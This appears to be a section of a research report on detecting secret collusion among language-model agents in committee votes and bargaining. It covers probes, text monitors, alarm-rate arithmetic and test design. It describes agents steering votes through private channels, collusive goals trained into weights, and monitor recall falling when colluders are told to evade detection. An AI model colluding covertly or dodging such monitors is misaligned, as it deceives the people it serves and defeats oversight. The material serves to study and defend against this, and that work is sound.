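|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | An instruction to steer the vote secretly towards a target option, and a private channel if there were several of them | 1,000 | 41% |
| Honest coordination | An honest reason to compare notes, and the same kind of channel | 600 | 2% |
| Refusal | The collusion instruction, plus a note that they had decided against it | 300 | 4% |
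| Lone deceiver | The collusion instruction, and an order to act alone | 300 | 43% |
| Open preference | A preference for the target that they could disclose | 150 | 1% |
| Cost pressure | Nothing private, but a public notice favoured the target | 150 | – |
| Ordinary | Nothing | 700 | – |
| Free choice | The collusion instruction, with the decision left to them | 900 | – |
| Honest free choice | The honest reason, with the decision left to them | 200 | – |

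The paper's figure of 2,500 committee episodes matches the first six rows. The main comparison is between the 1,000 attempts and 1,900 innocent committees, and excludes the lone deceivers and the free choices. Each instruction had five wordings, and the researchers always tested a probe on scenarios and wordings that were not in its training data.

These agents made no offers, had no reservation values and couldn't walk away, and the experimenters chose the colluders' goals. The detection rates are therefore a poor guide to how well detection would work in negotiations, but a test on bargaining agents could easily repeat the faults that showed up in the committee tests.

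### Scoring after the vote

NARCBench scores its committees after the vote, when the data already include the votes. In successful collusion, every colluder votes for the target. Mohsin and Rahman tested a rule that used no model and flagged any committee in which someone had voted for the target, and it had an AUROC of 0.990. Before the vote, the same rule detected no collusion because no votes had been cast.

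Two language models that judged the transcripts scored 0.97 after the vote but 0.67 before it. Part of the difference may be because the scores before the vote also cover the 588 failed attempts, which may be harder to spot.

The same rule also shows how a high AUROC can mislead. In a second task, agents reviewed code changes, and honest boards sometimes approved the change that the colluders wanted. The rule still reached an AUROC of 0.98 after the vote, but it caught only 15% of cases at a 1% false-alarm rate.

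In a negotiation over a single sale, the final price or the message of acceptance reveals the outcome, so a detector that sees either one can recognise a high price without predicting it. Repeated markets are harder to test on because each round's price is both a result and a clue to later prices. There, the label has to come from rounds that the detector never sees.

### Detecting the instruction instead of the decision

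Mohsin and Rahman first trained a probe as Rose and colleagues did, on colluders and honest agents. The probe could not tell colluders from agents that received the same instruction but refused (AUROC 0.46). They also rebuilt another published detector, AcMAS, which flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

They then trained a stronger probe, including the refusers and the other innocent groups among its honest examples. Before the vote, it caught 86% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, and it separated individual colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00.

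To find out why, the researchers deleted the instruction and the private messages from the model's input and scored the same public messages again. The AUROC fell to 0.61. In three repeats, with two other models and with the code reviews, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. Deleting text may exaggerate the fall, because the probe wasn't trained on such inputs. The probe also flagged 59% of the committees in which the colluders had the instruction but neither made a private deal nor voted for the target, and this result doesn't have that weakness.

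The free-choice committees gave a better test of whether a probe can detect a decision. All the selected agents had the same instruction, but some joined the scheme and others refused, so a probe trained on their choices can't rely on the instruction. This probe had an AUROC of 0.73 on the original colluders and refusers with the instruction deleted, compared with 0.61 for the other probe. The model's internal states therefore seem to contain some trace of the decision.

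That trace is still too weak for a reliable alarm. The best version of the probe, which the researchers describe as exploratory, caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Its worst false alarms came from agents that coordinated honestly, which suggests that it partly detects agreement of any kind. That would be a serious flaw when monitoring bargaining agents, since their purpose is to reach agreement.

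A probe that detects instructions could still help a marketplace discover that a user had told an agent to fix prices. But the sellers in the pricing experiments received no such instruction, and their prices often rose anyway. If every seller is given the same instruction to make a profit, such a probe will find no difference between them.

Mohsin and Rahman came closer to that situation by training the collusive goal into some agents' weights, so that no prompt mentioned it. With an AUROC of 0.995, the stronger probe separated these agents from others trained on honest coordination. But at its old threshold, it also flagged 21% of the committees with the honestly trained agents. Because the experimenters put the goal there, the result doesn't show that probes can detect collusion that agents arrive at by themselves.

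All these probes require access to the internal states of every agent. A company that runs both sides of a negotiation might have that access, but a regulator or a marketplace where each firm brings its own agent would not, and would usually have to work from the text.

### How much the public text can show

In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. To measure how much the agents' public positions revealed, Mohsin and Rahman used a language model to label which option each message supported. They then trained a classifier on every agent's position in every round. The classifier caught 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

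The paper treats this as an upper bound for any monitor that reads only the public record, but it applies only to monitors that use positions alone. In the same test, a classifier based on word frequencies caught 20% of attempts and the better of the two language-model judges caught 25%, so the wording must have contained some clues that the positions didn't. The results also varied by task, and the position-based classifier caught 36% of attempts in the code reviews.

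In bargaining, an agent's position is its offer. Sellers that collude to fix prices can hide their reasons from the buyer, but they eventually have to quote a price, so their offers may reveal more than a committee member's position does. However, the first message or two may contain no price, and a high first price is also normal in honest haggling.

The monitor's results also depend on which conversation it can read. The colluders on the committees planned in a private channel that the monitor couldn't see, so the 5% figure is most relevant to someone who sees only what sellers write to buyers. A monitor that can read the sellers' messages to each other might find an open proposal to collude, as in the metals auction.

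### Why most alarms may be false

To estimate how many alarms would be true, let $\pi$ be the share of talks that are collusive, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1 - \pi) F}$$

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 negotiations are collusive. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the other 9,900 produce 99 false alarms. A detector with a recall of 45% also raises 45 true alarms, so about 31% of its alarms are true. With a recall of 5%, it raises only 5 true alarms, so about 5% of its alarms are true.

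| Recall | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1% | 45 | 99 | 31% |
| 5% | 1% | 5 | 99 | 5% |
| 24% | 0.1% | 24 | 10 | 71% |
| 45% | 4% | 45 | 396 | 10% |

The third row uses another result for the probe trained on free choices, which caught only 24% of attempts at a 0.1% false alarm rate, but most of its alarms are correct. Which setting is better depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person reads each flagged transcript, the first setting leaves 144 to read instead of 10,000, and nearly a third of those would be collusive. If an alarm cancels the deal automatically, the first setting would cancel 99 honest deals to stop 45 collusive ones.

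The last row shows what happens if the false-alarm rate is higher in use than in testing. This is a realistic worry because false alarms rose from 1% to 4% when Mohsin and Rahman moved their stronger probe from code reviews to committees without changing its threshold.

The 1% share of collusive talks is an illustration, since nobody knows the real share. Many experiments make half of their cases collusive, which makes a detector's alarms look more reliable than they would be where collusion is rare. If half the talks were collusive, 98% of the alarms from the detector in the first row would be correct.

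### Checking after every message

A monitor that follows a conversation has several chances to raise a false alarm. With four independent checks at 1% each, the chance of at least one in an innocent talk is

$$1 - 0.99^4 \approx 0.039$$

or about 3.9%. In the example of 10,000 negotiations, that would mean about 390 false alarms instead of 99. Real checks overlap because each one includes the earlier messages, so the actual rate would probably be somewhat lower.

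The simplest remedy is to set each check's false-alarm rate at 0.25%, which keeps the total below 1% but lowers recall. A better one is to set a single threshold for the whole conversation. This means recording the highest score in each of many innocent conversations and choosing a level that only 1% of those scores exceed. Mohsin and Rahman set their live alarm this way, and it caught 93% of attempts with a measured false-alarm rate of 0.8%. It usually fired in the round when the instruction arrived, but this speed is less impressive because the probe was mostly detecting the instruction.

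Rose and colleagues describe a method that works for a conversation of any length, though they leave testing it to future work. The monitor keeps a running total of the evidence, which starts at 1. At each check it calculates $p$, the chance that an innocent talk would produce a score at least this suspicious, and multiplies the total by

$$\frac{1 - p + p \ln p}{p (\ln p)^2}$$

The detector raises an alarm if the total reaches 100. At most 1% of innocent talks will ever reach that level, if each $p$ is accurate given the messages before it.

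This guarantee delays the alarm. A message with $p = 0.01$ multiplies the total by about 4.45, so three in a row bring it only to 88, and the alarm would sound at the fourth. An unremarkable message with $p = 0.5$ multiplies the total by 0.64, which delays the alarm further. The supply-chain agents usually reached a deal in about three rounds, so with one check per round this alarm would often come too late unless an early message was extremely suspicious.

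### What a sound test would look like for bargaining agents

In a fair test, researchers would set the opening window in advance, for example as the first two messages from each seller's agent, and exclude talks that ended within it. If two sellers agreed to fix prices within the window, the researchers should report that case separately, because finding it would be detection rather than forecasting. The label has to depend only on what happens after the window, including prices and later messages.

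The innocent talks matter as much as the collusive ones. Mohsin and Rahman trained a classifier on nothing but message length, speaking position, number of messages and committee size. It separated colluders from ordinary agents with an AUROC of 0.88, but from refusers with only 0.54. A test that used only ordinary agents for comparison could therefore make a worthless detector look good. For sellers' agents, suitable honest look-alikes would include:

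- sellers that receive a proposal to fix prices and refuse it
- sellers that coordinate for a legitimate reason, such as sharing a delivery service
- sellers whose costs have all risen, so that their prices rise together without any understanding
- a seller that holds out for a high price alone

A comparison with ordinary buyers and sellers would also show whether the detector mistakes friendly dealmaking for collusion.

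The detector should then be tested on products, market rules, instructions and models that were absent from its training data. Both committee studies tested their probes on new scenarios, but they trained and tested each probe on the same model. Different models have different internal states, so a probe usually has to be retrained for each one. A text monitor doesn't depend on internal states, so it can be tested on unfamiliar models without retraining. A marketplace where agents come from many companies would need a monitor that works on such models. As with deadlock, the detector's forecast should also beat simple ones based on the offers, the roles and the identities of the models.

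Some agents in the test should know that a monitor is watching. When Mohsin and Rahman told their agents about the monitor, its recall fell from 87% to 71%, and to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade detection. Most of the loss came from a general drop in scores, and resetting the threshold recovered much of the lost recall. An operator can reset the threshold using only honest talks from the new setting.

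The number of innocent talks limits how low a false-alarm rate the test can confirm. If a detector raises no false alarms in about 300 innocent talks, researchers can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 1%. Confirming a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. The test can use far fewer collusive talks, though a recall of 45% measured on 100 of them would still have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The test set doesn't need to match the real share of collusive talks, because researchers can measure recall and the false-alarm rate separately, then calculate what fraction of alarms would be correct for any share of collusion they think plausible.
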